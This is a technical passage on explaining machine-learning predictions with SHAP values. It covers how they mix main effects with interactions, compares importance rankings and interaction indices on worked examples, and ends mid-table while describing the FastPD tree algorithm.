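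| All three | Hour and temperature interact more strongly on days off |

The model predicts about as many rentals on working days as on days off, on average over the other features, so the partial dependence plot for working day is flat. Someone who saw only that plot might remove the feature. The SHAP plot helps prevent this mistake because the SHAP values of working day vary, even though the feature has no main effect. These values consist entirely of shares of interactions.

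But the SHAP plot doesn't show that the main effect is absent, or at which hours a working day raises the prediction. Colouring the plot by hour would probably reveal those hours, since that interaction is strong and involves only two features. Herbinger and colleagues found the same difference in bicycle data by drawing separate curves for working days and days off. A single colour scale isn't enough for the three-way interaction, because it can show only one feature besides the one on the horizontal axis.

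Hiabu and colleagues conclude that the full decomposition gives a more comprehensive picture than SHAP values, even when pairwise interaction values are added, and for these three features it clearly does. But their figure shows only some of the model's interactions, and the number of plots grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so an analyst needs a measure of importance to decide which components to look at.

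### How a ranking loses interactions

The usual ranking orders features by their mean absolute SHAP value. Lundberg and colleagues used this order in their summary plot, which has a row for each feature and a dot in each row for every person. They argued that older measures of feature importance for trees can go wrong, and gave an example with two small models that predict disease risk from fever and cough. In the second model, cough adds more to the prediction than fever does. Mean absolute SHAP ranks cough first, but two popular measures, how often trees split on a feature and how much those splits reduce the error, rank fever first.

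Written in terms of components, as Hiabu and colleagues do, mean absolute SHAP is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_k(X)| = \mathbb{E}\,\bigg|\sum_{S \ni k} \frac{f_S(X_S)}{|S|}\bigg|.$$

The absolute value comes after the sum, so positive and negative parts have already cancelled. As an alternative, Hiabu and colleagues propose taking the absolute value of each component first:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigg[\sum_{S \ni k} \frac{|f_S(X_S)|}{|S|}\bigg]$$

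This component-wise importance is never smaller than mean absolute SHAP, and the two are equal only if a feature's parts never have opposite signs.

Take $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ again, now with independent features that are 1 or −1 with equal probability. The SHAP values of feature 1 in the four possible cases are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so its mean absolute SHAP is 1. The main effect always has size 1, and so does half of the interaction, so its component-wise importance is 2. (In Example 2.9 of their paper, Hiabu and colleagues print the interaction with a minus sign. Their own equal-share formula requires a plus, although the score of 1 comes out the same either way.)

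Feature 1 also gets a score of 1 in the model $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction. If we replace the interaction coefficient 2 with $c$, the SHAP value of feature 1 has size $|1 + c/2|$ in half of the cases and $|1 - c/2|$ in the other half. The average is exactly 1 as long as $c$ is between −2 and 2, because the interaction adds as much in one half as it subtracts in the other.

| Coefficient $c$ of the interaction | Mean absolute SHAP of feature 1 | Component-wise importance of feature 1 |
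|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

### A ranking of four features

Cancellation can also change the feature ranking. Hiabu and colleagues computed both kinds of importance for boosted trees trained on the sum $x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4$.

Features 1 and 3 were equally important by mean absolute SHAP value, and features 2 and 4 were less important. Separating the SHAP values into main-effect and interaction components showed that feature 1 has only a main effect, features 2 and 4 have only interactions, and feature 3 has both. Similarly, in the bicycle model, hour and temperature have both kinds of effect, but working day has only interactions.

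If the features are independent and each equals 1 or −1, you can calculate the scores for this function by hand. Each number in the middle three columns is the average size of a feature's share.

| Feature | Main effect | Two-way interaction | Three-way interaction | Component-wise importance | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
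| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Mean absolute SHAP gives features 1 and 3 similar scores, as in Hiabu and colleagues' result. When importance is measured component by component, feature 3 is more than twice as important as feature 1, and feature 2 moves ahead of feature 1. Features 2 and 4 tie on mean absolute SHAP because the two-way interaction, which involves feature 2 but not feature 4, adds nothing to feature 2's score on average.

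Hiabu and colleagues admit that their component-wise measure, unlike the usual additive importance measures, is not derived from a theoretical requirement, and that it needs more research. The measure can also give a positive score to a component that is the same for every case. This can happen when features are correlated, because a component can then be a nonzero constant, such as the main effect of −2*c* for feature 2 in Liu and colleagues' model $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, where *c* is the average product of the features. The measure may therefore be most useful for showing separate bars for main effects and interactions, which a reader can inspect without relying on the total.

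The ranking also depends on how the SHAP values are summarized. In the income model from the SHAP documentation, age ranks first by mean absolute SHAP, but capital gains rank first by the largest value or the 95th percentile, because few people have large capital gains but those gains strongly affect their predictions. *Global Explanations for Tree-Based Models*, the manual by Wright, Meyer and colleagues, offers both mean absolute value and mean square for ranking components, and warns that the two rankings can differ.

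### Removing features with low scores

Scientists often use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features to drop. The four-case model $x_1 - 4x_1x_2^2$ shows why this is unsafe. Feature 1 has a mean absolute SHAP of zero, but without it $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ are indistinguishable, even though the model predicts 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. This keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the dependence between features, so the shuffled data include combinations missing from the original data. In the four-case example, a quarter of the shuffled cases have nonzero values for both features. In those cases, feature 1 has a SHAP value of 2 or −2, which raises its mean absolute SHAP value from 0 to 0.5.

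A low score on shuffled data is provably a valid reason to drop a feature. Suppose the model has $d$ features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the score of a feature is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that doesn't use the feature differs from the model by less than $d^2\varepsilon$ in mean squared error, measured on the shuffled data. A similar result, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular method of approximating SHAP values.

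The guarantee is weak in practice. With 20 features, keeping the mean squared difference below 0.01 would require a score of at most 0.000025. The guarantee also doesn't cover the order of the remaining features, which still depends on how main effects and interactions cancel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure to people who would use SHAP to remove features anyway, and don't recommend it as a first choice because better methods exist.

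### Rankings that divide the variance

Owen's variance-based Shapley values, known as Shapley effects, rank features without this cancellation. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, define the value of a set of features as the variance that those features explain:

$$V(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\big)$$

A feature's Shapley effect is its contribution to the explained variance, averaged over all orders in which the features can be learned and divided by the total variance. The effects are never negative, because learning another feature cannot reduce the explained variance, and they add up to one.

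For $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with independent ±1 features, each main effect has a variance of 1 and the interaction has a variance of 4. Each feature gets the variance of its main effect plus half of the interaction's, $1 + 4/2 = 3$ out of a total of 6, or 50%. Without the interaction, each would still get 50%, but of a total of 2. Percentages alone don't show whether a model has interactions, so reports need to include the variances too.

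In the four-feature function, the Shapley effects are 14%, 26%, 40% and 19%. Feature 1 ranks last, although its mean absolute SHAP value was almost equal to feature 3's. This is partly because of cancellation and partly because variance gives more weight to large components. The three-way interaction, with a coefficient of −2, accounts for four sevenths of the total variance.

With independent features, squaring the SHAP values before averaging them prevents the components from cancelling on average, because they are uncorrelated. But it also squares each feature's share of an interaction, so a pair interaction contributes a quarter of its variance to each feature instead of half. In the two-feature example, each feature scores $1 + 4/4 = 2$. The two scores add up to 4 out of a total variance of 6, which leaves a third of the variance unassigned.

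A Shapley effect still merges main effects and interactions into one number, even though they can't cancel. Two older measures, the Sobol' indices, help separate them when features are independent. The first-order index includes only the variance of a feature's main effect, while the total index also includes the full variance of all its interactions. In the two-feature example, the indices are 17% and 83%, and the Shapley effect is between them at 50%. A large gap between the two indices means the feature acts mostly through interactions. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) also points out that the indices give computable bounds on the Shapley effects.

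When features are correlated, Shapley effects can give credit to a feature the model ignores, because they define explained variance through conditional averages. In Cho and Joseph's example, the model is $f(x) = x_1$ and the features are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. Feature 2, which the model ignores, gets a share of $\rho^2/2$, or 32% at a correlation of 0.8. Proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, give it zero. In Cho and Joseph's example $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, where features 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9, feature 3 has a Shapley effect of 20% but a proportional marginal effect of 0.00005%.

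Correlation also makes interactions harder to find. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Shapley effects can't separate a pure interaction from dependence between the features. In an example from König and colleagues, the interaction and the dependence cancel out, and each feature has a Shapley effect of 50%, as it would with neither.

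## Computing interaction values alongside SHAP values

An analyst can find the main effects and interactions behind a SHAP value without computing every component. An interaction index assigns one number to each feature and each group of features up to a chosen order, usually two. It must also account for higher-order interactions, and some indices add part of these to the numbers for single features, which then no longer equal the main effects.

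### A matrix for each prediction

In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), SHAP's developers Lundberg, Erion and colleagues wrote that the simplicity of giving each feature one number comes "at the cost of combining main and interaction effects". Their remedy is the SHAP interaction value, which Lundberg and colleagues had introduced in a 2018 paper. It replaces the list of $d$ SHAP values for each prediction with a $d \times d$ matrix.

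The entry for features $i$ and $j$ measures how much knowing $j$ changes the contribution of $i$. If the features in $S$ are already known, that change is

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S).$$

The matrix entry is half of a weighted average of these changes:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S)$$

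Without the factor 1/2, $\phi_{ij}$ would be the SHAP value of $i$ when $j$ is always known minus its SHAP value when $j$ is never known. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) explains that the factor splits the interaction equally between $\phi_{ij}$ and $\phi_{ji}$. The diagonal entry is the rest of the SHAP value, $\phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\phi_{ij}$, which Lundberg and colleagues call the main effect. Each row therefore adds up to the feature's SHAP value.

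For Hiabu and colleagues' misleading zero, the case $(1, -0.7)$, the matrix is:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 |

The two off-diagonal entries add up to the whole interaction, −0.8. Other indices express a pair's whole interaction as a single number, so results from different software may differ by a factor of two.

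shapiq's *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction by the developers of that Python package, has an example from the Californian housing data. A model predicts a price of $454,000 for a house near San Francisco, and longitude and latitude both have positive SHAP values. With interaction values for pairs, longitude keeps a large contribution of its own, but latitude's contribution comes entirely from its interaction with longitude.

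### A main effect where none exists

The diagonal of the matrix contains the main effects in a model with only two features, but it may not in a model with more. Take the model $x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the case $(1, 1, 1)$. The model's output is 1 and its average output is 0. The expected output stays at 0 until all three features are known, so the only component is a three-way interaction of size 1, and each feature's SHAP value is 1/3.

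For features 1 and 2, $\nabla_{12}$ is 0 if feature 3 is unknown and 1 if it is known. Both possibilities have the same weight, so the average is 1/2 and each of the two matrix entries is 1/4. The diagonal entry for feature 1 is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4} = -\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

According to the matrix, the model has three negative main effects and three positive pair interactions. In fact it has neither.

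The same calculation works for an interaction among any number $t$ of features. The change $\nabla_{ij}$ is nonzero only if the other $t-2$ members are known, which has a total weight of $1/(t-1)$. Each member's SHAP value includes $1/t$ of the interaction, and the matrix subtracts half of $1/(t-1)$ for each of the $t-1$ pairs the member belongs to. This leaves $1/t - 1/2$ on the diagonal:

$$\phi_{ii} = f_i - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j<k<l} f_{ijkl} - \dots$$

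This formula contains no pair interactions, so the matrix does separate them from the main effects. Interactions among three or more features enter with the wrong sign, and their weight grows with the number of features. In the San Francisco example, latitude may have no main effect, or it may have one that part of a larger interaction offsets.

A feature's standalone effect always equals its main effect, so comparing it with the diagonal entry for the same value function can reveal interactions of three or more features with little computation. If the two values differ, the model has such interactions in this case, but if they agree, the interactions may still be present and cancel out.

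### Three indices for any order

Bordt and von Luxburg extend the matrix to higher orders with n-Shapley values, which give a number $\Phi^n_S$ to every group $S$ of up to $n$ features. They start from the Shapley interaction index $\Delta_S$, which game theorists developed in the 1990s. For a single feature it is the SHAP value, and for a pair it is the weighted average of $\nabla_{ij}$, without the halving. The numbers for all these groups add up to too much, so each increase in order corrects the smaller groups:

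$$\Phi^n_S = \begin{cases} \Delta_S & \text{if } |S| = n \\ \Phi^{n-1}_S + B_{n-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{|K| = n-|S|} \Delta_{S\cup K} & \text{if } |S| < n \end{cases}$$

The sum runs over groups $K$ of features outside $S$. The coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers, such as $B_1 = -1/2$ and $B_2 = 1/6$. These coefficients make the interaction values add up to the prediction minus the average.

In the three-way example, each single feature gets a value of 1/3 at order 1. At order 2, each pair gets 1/2 and each single feature gets $1/3 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1/2 + 1/2) = -1/6$, as in the matrix. Order 3 is high enough to remove the spurious effects. The group of three gets 1, each pair gets $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$ and each single feature gets $-1/6 + 1/6 = 0$.

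*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index that keeps larger interactions out of the values for groups smaller than a chosen size, called the order. Each of these smaller groups gets exactly its own component. Groups of the chosen size get their own components plus equal shares of any larger component that involves all their features. For order 2, a pair's value is the average of $\nabla_{ij}$ over random orderings of the features, computed each time with only the features that come before both members known. In the three-way example, $\nabla_{ij}$ is 1 for the pair that comes last and 0 for the other two pairs. Each pair comes last in a third of the orderings, so it gets 1/3, and each single feature gets 0.

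*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) builds on the fact that SHAP values solve a regression problem. Among additive explanations that match the value function exactly when none or all of the features are known, SHAP values give the best weighted approximation to it over all sets of known features. Faith-Shap keeps the same weights and constraints but also assigns values to groups of features up to the chosen order.

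One can solve the three-way example by hand. Let $a$ be the number for each single feature and $b$ the number for each pair. The total must be 1, so $3a + 3b = 1$. With one feature known, the approximation is $a$. With two known, it is $2a + b$, which equals $a + 1/3$ because $b = 1/3 - a$. The true value is 0 in both cases, and the two cases have equal weight when there are three features. Minimizing $a^2 + (a + 1/3)^2$ gives $a = -1/6$ and $b = 1/2$, which match the n-Shapley values.

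The indices stop agreeing when the interaction has more than three features. The table shows each index's order-2 values for a pure interaction of magnitude 1, calculated from the closed-form formulas.

| Members of the interaction | n-Shapley: pair | n-Shapley: single | Shapley–Taylor: pair | Shapley–Taylor: single | Faith-Shap: pair | Faith-Shap: single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
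| 4 | 0.33 | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

When an interaction among ten features has a value of 1, the n-Shapley values of the 45 pairs add up to 5 and those of the ten single features add up to −4, which together make 1.

### Which index to prefer

Shapley's axioms allow only one rule for assigning values to single features. Tsai and colleagues point out that the natural extensions of these axioms to groups of features do not determine a unique rule, so each interaction index needs some further principle. Choosing an index therefore means deciding what its values should mean.

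Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for the Shapley–Taylor index with the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, in which each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). When all three are present, Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. The SHAP interaction matrix gives each pair $c/2$ and each single feature less than 1. They report the single-feature value as $1 - c/3$, but the definition in their paper gives $1 - c/6$, so the value wrongly turns negative when $c$ is above 6, not 3 as they state.

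Suppose a majority-voting model returns 1 if at least two of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. Relative to having all three absent, no feature has a main effect, each pair has an interaction of 1, and the three-way interaction is −2. At order 2, the three-way interaction adds $-2/2$ to each pair's n-Shapley value and $2/6$ to each single feature's, so each pair gets 0 and each feature gets 1/3. An analyst would conclude that the features act independently, even though the model consists entirely of interactions. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each single feature.

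Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor ignores how a feature behaves in larger groups. In one of their examples, eleven workers are available for a task that needs at least two. Each worker adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because of friction. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to those amounts. Shapley–Taylor gives each worker 0, because one worker alone achieves nothing, and each pair +0.1, although friction lowers the payoff.

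Both positions are reasonable because the two methods serve different purposes. Shapley–Taylor suits someone who wants to separate the main effects from the rest of a SHAP value, because its single-feature numbers at order 2 are exactly the main effects. Its pair numbers are less reliable because they contain everything else. Faith-Shap suits someone who wants a short formula for the model's output when various features are unknown. In the three-way example, its squared error over the partly known states is half that of Shapley–Taylor, and its negative single-feature numbers make this better fit possible.

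### When all the indices agree

These differences don't matter if the model has no interactions above the chosen order. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a GAM of order $n$, then n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $n$ all give each group exactly its component. This holds for marginal filling-in even when the features are dependent, but conditional filling-in also requires independent features, because correlation can otherwise create interactions of higher order than the model has, as it did for $x_1 + x_2$. SHAP values are the case $n = 1$, and the SHAP interaction matrix is exact for pairwise models.

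A recent medical model meets the condition by design. Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland (2026), in *B-SLIM*, estimate how much a treatment's benefit varies between patients, using a formula with only single covariates and products of two. If the covariates are centred, so that each averages zero, the SHAP value of covariate $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k\neq j}\beta_{jk}\big(x_jx_k - \mathbb{E}[X_jX_k]\big),$$

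where $\beta_j$ and $\beta_{jk}$ are the fitted coefficients. Balci and colleagues use this formula to report a main-effect part and an interaction part for each covariate. With correlated covariates, the split isn't quite the one in the SHAP interaction matrix, whose diagonal entry is $\beta_jx_j - \sum_k \beta_{jk}\mathbb{E}[X_jX_k]$. The difference is the same for every patient, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

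Whether a model satisfies the condition also depends on the scale of its output. Langbein and colleagues prove this for the Cox model, the standard model for the time until an event. Its usual form has no interactions on the log-hazard scale, which is the logarithm of the momentary risk, but it does have interactions when the output being explained is the risk itself or the probability of survival. Suppose two risk factors each double the risk. Their effects add up on the logarithmic scale. On the original scale, the risk is 1 with neither factor, 2 with either one and 4 with both. Adding the two separate increases to the starting risk would give only 3, so relative to a patient with neither factor, there is an interaction of 1. An analyst who wants few interactions should therefore try the scale on which the model adds its effects. Langbein and colleagues' method, SurvSHAP-IQ, computes interaction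 values separately for each point in time.

In their Figure 2, Bordt and von Luxburg show the effect of raising the order for a model that doesn't meet the condition. They trained a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, on income data with ten features. Then they plotted the value for age against age at orders 1, 2, 4 and 10. At order 1 the plot shows the usual scattered SHAP values. The scatter narrows as the order rises, because more of the interactions get their own values, and at order 10 the dots form a single curve, the main effect of age.

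Raising the order by one doesn't always narrow the scatter. A five-way interaction contributes 1/5 of its size to a SHAP value (order 1) but $1/5 - 1/2 = -3/10$ of its size to the single-feature value at order 2. A model dominated by such interactions would therefore have a wider scatter at order 2 than at order 1.

Estimating higher-order interactions also requires more background data. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard functions, which consist of one interaction among all the features involved, using 100 to a million samples per evaluation of the value function. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but with any reasonable number of samples they could only detect a seven-way one. Too few samples also produced spurious lower-order effects. For a nearest-neighbours classifier on travel data, 500 samples were enough for main effects but created false four-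 and five-way interactions. With 5,000 samples, the results were nearly the same overall as with all 133,549.

### Redundant or blocked

An interaction value, even an exact one, isn't enough to determine how a feature acts. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that in a random forest for Boston house prices, most of the influential feature pairs had an interaction opposite in sign to their main effects. They interpret such features as substitutes for each other, but Oh shows that an interaction value alone can't establish this.

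Suppose two features are independent and each is high half of the time. An OR model returns 1 if at least one feature is high, and an AND model returns 1 only if both are. We compare a case where both features are high in the OR model with a case where only feature 1 is high in the AND model.

| | OR, both high | AND, only feature 1 high |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
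| Feature 1 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 known | 1 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | 0 |
| Standalone effect of feature 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In-context effect of feature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | **−0.25** | **−0.25** |
| Standalone effect of feature 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In both the OR case and the AND case, the interaction is −0.25 and feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0.125. Feature 1 adds nothing once feature 2 is known, because feature 2 alone already makes the output 1 in the OR case and 0 in the AND case. Of the main effects and the interaction, only the standalone effect of feature 2 differs between the two cases.

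Oh builds this comparison into a method that labels each feature of a prediction. For every background case $z$, it runs the model on four inputs: the case $x$ itself, $x$ with the feature's value from $z$, $z$ with the feature's value from $x$, and $z$ itself. Averages over the background cases give three effects:

$$\begin{aligned} A &= \text{mean of } f(x_i, z_{-i}) - f(z) && \text{(standalone effect)} \\ B &= \text{mean of } f(x) - f(x_{-i}, z_i) && \text{(in-context effect)} \\ C &= \text{mean of } f(x_{-i}, z_i) - f(z) && \text{(effect of the remaining features)} \end{aligned}$$

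The subscript $-i$ stands for all features except $i$. The difference $D = B - A$ is the feature's total interaction. The method then applies the first of the following rules that fits.

| Label | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | $A$ and $B$ are both negligible | The feature has no relevant effect |
| Standalone | $D$ is small | It acts the same alone and in context |
| Reversed | $A$ and $B$ have opposite signs and neither is negligible | The context turns its effect around |
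| Amplified | $B$ is larger than $A$ in size | The context strengthens its effect |
| Redundant | $C$ has the sign of $A$ and at least half the size of $D$ | The other features replace its effect |
| Gated | None of the above | The context weakens or blocks its effect |

An effect is negligible if its magnitude is below a threshold, by default a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. $D$ also counts as small if it is at most a tenth of the larger of $A$ and $B$. To allow for sampling error, Oh resamples the background cases 300 times and reports the most frequent label and how often it occurred. In Hiabu and colleagues' example, where the effects are 0.4 and −0.4, the label would be "reversed", which is more informative than the misleading SHAP value of zero.

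### How well the labels work

Oh first tested whether the method finds the right pairs, using functions of eight features with known interactions. For each pair, the method computes $\nabla_{ij}$ with all other features known. Oh applied it to the true functions and then to random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to noisy samples from those functions. Precision is the share of the $k$ top-scoring pairs that are real interactions, where $k$ is the number of real interactions in the function.

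| Model | Oh's method | n-Shapley values, order 2 | TreeSHAP interaction values |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 | |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.906 |
| Boosted trees | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 | |

Oh concedes that the dedicated indices find pairs slightly better and recommends the method for its labels. In a second test, the function and case determined the correct label in advance, such as "gated" for an AND with an unmet condition. Oh's method was right in 86–88% of cases, with 74% for redundant features and 76% for gated ones. A scheme that used only a feature's own number and its pair value was right about half the time overall, but it never identified redundant or gated features because it had no information that could distinguish the two.

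With the right information, Shapley quantities do as well. Oh applied the same rules to n-Shapley values of order 2, using the total attribution of all other features in place of $C$. The rules were right in 84–86% or 88–91% of cases, depending on the exact rule for redundancy. With TreeSHAP interaction values, they were right in 77–81% of cases and missed most reversed features. As Oh acknowledges, the advance is therefore in the rules, which anyone with a full set of interaction values can use.

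The labels on fitted models matched those on the true functions 95% of the time at the default threshold but only 60–70% at a threshold ten times lower, so anyone who reports a label should also report the threshold.

Oh compared labels with SHAP values for random forests trained on real data about insurance charges, wine quality, Californian housing and bicycle rentals. Among 3,993 pairs of entries whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%, the share with different labels ranged from 45% for insurance to 57% for housing. Among pairs where both entries concerned the same feature, the share was 36%. In two wines, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its interaction effect was 0.008 in one ("standalone") and 0.078 in the other ("amplified"). These figures cover only the 812 of 3,360 entries with a clear label other than "inactive", so they don't apply to all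 features with similar SHAP values.

In the insurance model, the labels separate smoking's main effect from its interactions. The main effect raises the predicted charge a great deal. The interactions add about $7,200 on average for smokers with a body mass index of at least 30 and subtract about $8,800 for other smokers. Oh didn't test whether such information helps people understand predictions. When features are correlated, the labels still depend on how one fills in the unknown features.

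### Cost and software

A model with 10 features has 55 values at order 2, which covers single features and pairs, and 175 at order 3, which adds triples. A kidney disease model by Lundberg and colleagues has 333 features, which gives more than 55,000 values at order 2. On that dataset, methods that only call the model and ignore its structure would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute reliable SHAP values, and more than three years to compute the interaction values.

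For tree models, an algorithm can avoid most of this computation by using the structure of the trees. TreeSHAP runs once per feature to get the interaction values for all pairs of features. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) describes a version for graphics processors in which the amount of computation depends on the depth of the trees instead of the number of features. With 333 features and trees six levels deep, the formulas imply that this version needs roughly 55 times less computation.

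For other models, one has to estimate the values from a sample of feature sets. Tsai and colleagues counted how many model evaluations each index needed to reach the same average accuracy for pairs:

| Data | Features | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor | Shapley interaction index | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 15 words | 887 | 2,781 | 3,960 | 32,768 |
| Bank marketing | 17 | 894 | 7,368 | 10,422 | 131,072 |

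The comparison favours Faith-Shap partly because the estimation methods differed. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with a regression that pushes small interactions to zero, and the other two by sampling random orders. Tsai and colleagues also left out the single-feature numbers, which are trivial to compute for Shapley–Taylor.

The shapiq package computes all three indices for any model and up to any order, with an exact algorithm for trees. In Oh's tests with eight features, computing all pair values for one prediction took 0.01 to 0.26 seconds with the tree algorithm and 0.09 to 1.8 seconds with the general algorithm. Oh's own method took 0.15 to 2.1 seconds. Bordt and von Luxburg's package, nshap, also computes all three indices but evaluates every subset, so it suits models with few features.

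With many features, screening can reduce the number of pairs to check. Oh ranks the features by the average size of their total interaction $D$, which takes about three model calls per feature and background case, and then examines only pairs among the top twelve. In tests with up to 200 features, the top twelve always included all ten interacting ones. At 50 features, screening cut the time from 41 to 4 seconds and found 71% of the true pairs, the same share as checking every pair with the same method. The tree algorithm found 81% in about the same time, so it remains the better tool for finding which features interact in tree ensembles.

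## Computing the complete decomposition

An interaction index of order two still includes the effects of interactions among three or more features in its terms for single features and pairs. The complete decomposition lists every component separately, but a model with $d$ features has $2^d$ components, one for each subset of features. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576.

Every component is built from partial dependence values, each an average over the background data. Computing all of them directly would take about a trillion model calls for twenty features, 1,000 cases to explain and 1,000 background cases. Models made of decision trees don't require most of this work.

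### Why trees make it feasible

Boosted trees and random forests sum or average the outputs of many trees, each of which uses only some of the features. One can decompose each tree separately, then sum or average the matching components to get those of the full model. Hiabu and colleagues prove this in their Corollary 2.4, which holds for any way of writing a model as a sum.

They illustrate the saving with a model of two trees, one that splits on features 1 and 2 and another that splits on features 3, 4 and 5. Treating the model as one function of five features requires 31 averages, some involving all five features. Treating the trees separately gives the same components with 3 + 7 = 10 averages, none involving more than three features.

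Even ten components are more than necessary here, because those for {4, 5} and {3, 4, 5} are zero. Both trees have depth 2, so the second must split on one feature at the top, say feature 3, and on features 4 and 5 in separate branches. No path from the top to a leaf contains both 4 and 5. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf's part depends only on the features along its path, so features 4 and 5 do not interact.

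For the same reason, a tree of depth $D$ has no interactions among more than $D$ features. The boosting package XGBoost uses a maximum depth of 6 by default. With twenty features, at most 60,460 of the 1,048,576 components can be nonzero at that depth, and at most 211 at depth 2.

### FastPD, step by step

Liu and colleagues developed an algorithm called FastPD that computes all the partial dependence values of a tree. It starts from the fact that the value for a known set $S$ is a sum over the leaves:

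$$v(S) = \sum_{j} c_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_S \text{ meets leaf } j\text{'s conditions on } S] \cdot \hat P(X_{\bar S} \text{ meets leaf } j\text{'s conditions on } \bar S)$$

Here $c_j$ is the output at leaf $j$, and $\hat P$ is a share of the background cases. The case being explained appears only in the middle factor, so FastPD computes the share once and reuses it for every case.

A small tree from the appendix of their paper shows how this works. It has two features, each either low or high. The output is 10 if the two match and −5 otherwise. Of the 2,500 background cases, 500 have both features low, 250 have only feature 1 low, 250 have only feature 2 low, and 1,500 have both high.

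The first step, which Liu and colleagues call augmentation, sends the background cases down the tree in several lists. Each list has a label, the set of features whose splits it ignores. At the top there is one list, with all the cases and an empty label. At a split on feature $k$, the algorithm does the following:

1. If a list's label contains $k$, the whole list goes down both branches. Otherwise the cases divide according to the split.
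2. If $k$ has not occurred higher up on this path, the algorithm also copies every list, adds $k$ to the copy's label, and sends the copy undivided down both branches.

Each leaf ends up with one list for every subset of the features on its path. The length of a list, divided by the number of background cases, is the share in the formula:

| Leaf | Output | No split ignored | Feature 1 ignored | Feature 2 ignored | Both ignored |
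|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 low, 2 high | −5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 high, 2 low | −5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Both high | 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The second step is evaluation. Take a case with both features low, and suppose only feature 1 is known. At the split on feature 1 the algorithm follows the case's own value, and at the split on feature 2 it takes both branches. It reaches the first two leaves and weights their outputs by the shares in the "feature 1 ignored" column:

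$$v(\{1\}) = 10 \cdot 0.3 - 5 \cdot 0.7 = -0.5$$

In the same way, $v(\emptyset) = 7$, $v(\{2\}) = -0.5$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 10$. Each feature therefore has a main effect of −7.5, the interaction is 18, and both SHAP values are −7.5 + 9 = 1.5.

FastPD gives exactly the same result as averaging over the background data directly. It also drops from $S$ any feature the tree doesn't use. Many subsets then lead to the same calculation, which FastPD does once and reuses.

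### What it costs

The table compares the computation needed for one tree. $D$ is the tree's depth, $F$ the number of features it uses, $R$ the computation needed for one model call, $n_e$ the number of cases to explain, and $n_b$ the number of background cases.

| Method | Cost | Gives all components? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct averaging | $R\,2^d\,n_e n_b$ | Yes, for any model |
| Friedman's 2001 tree method | $2^d\,2^D\,n_e$ | Yes, but only approximately |
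| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | $D^2\,2^D\,n_e$ | No |
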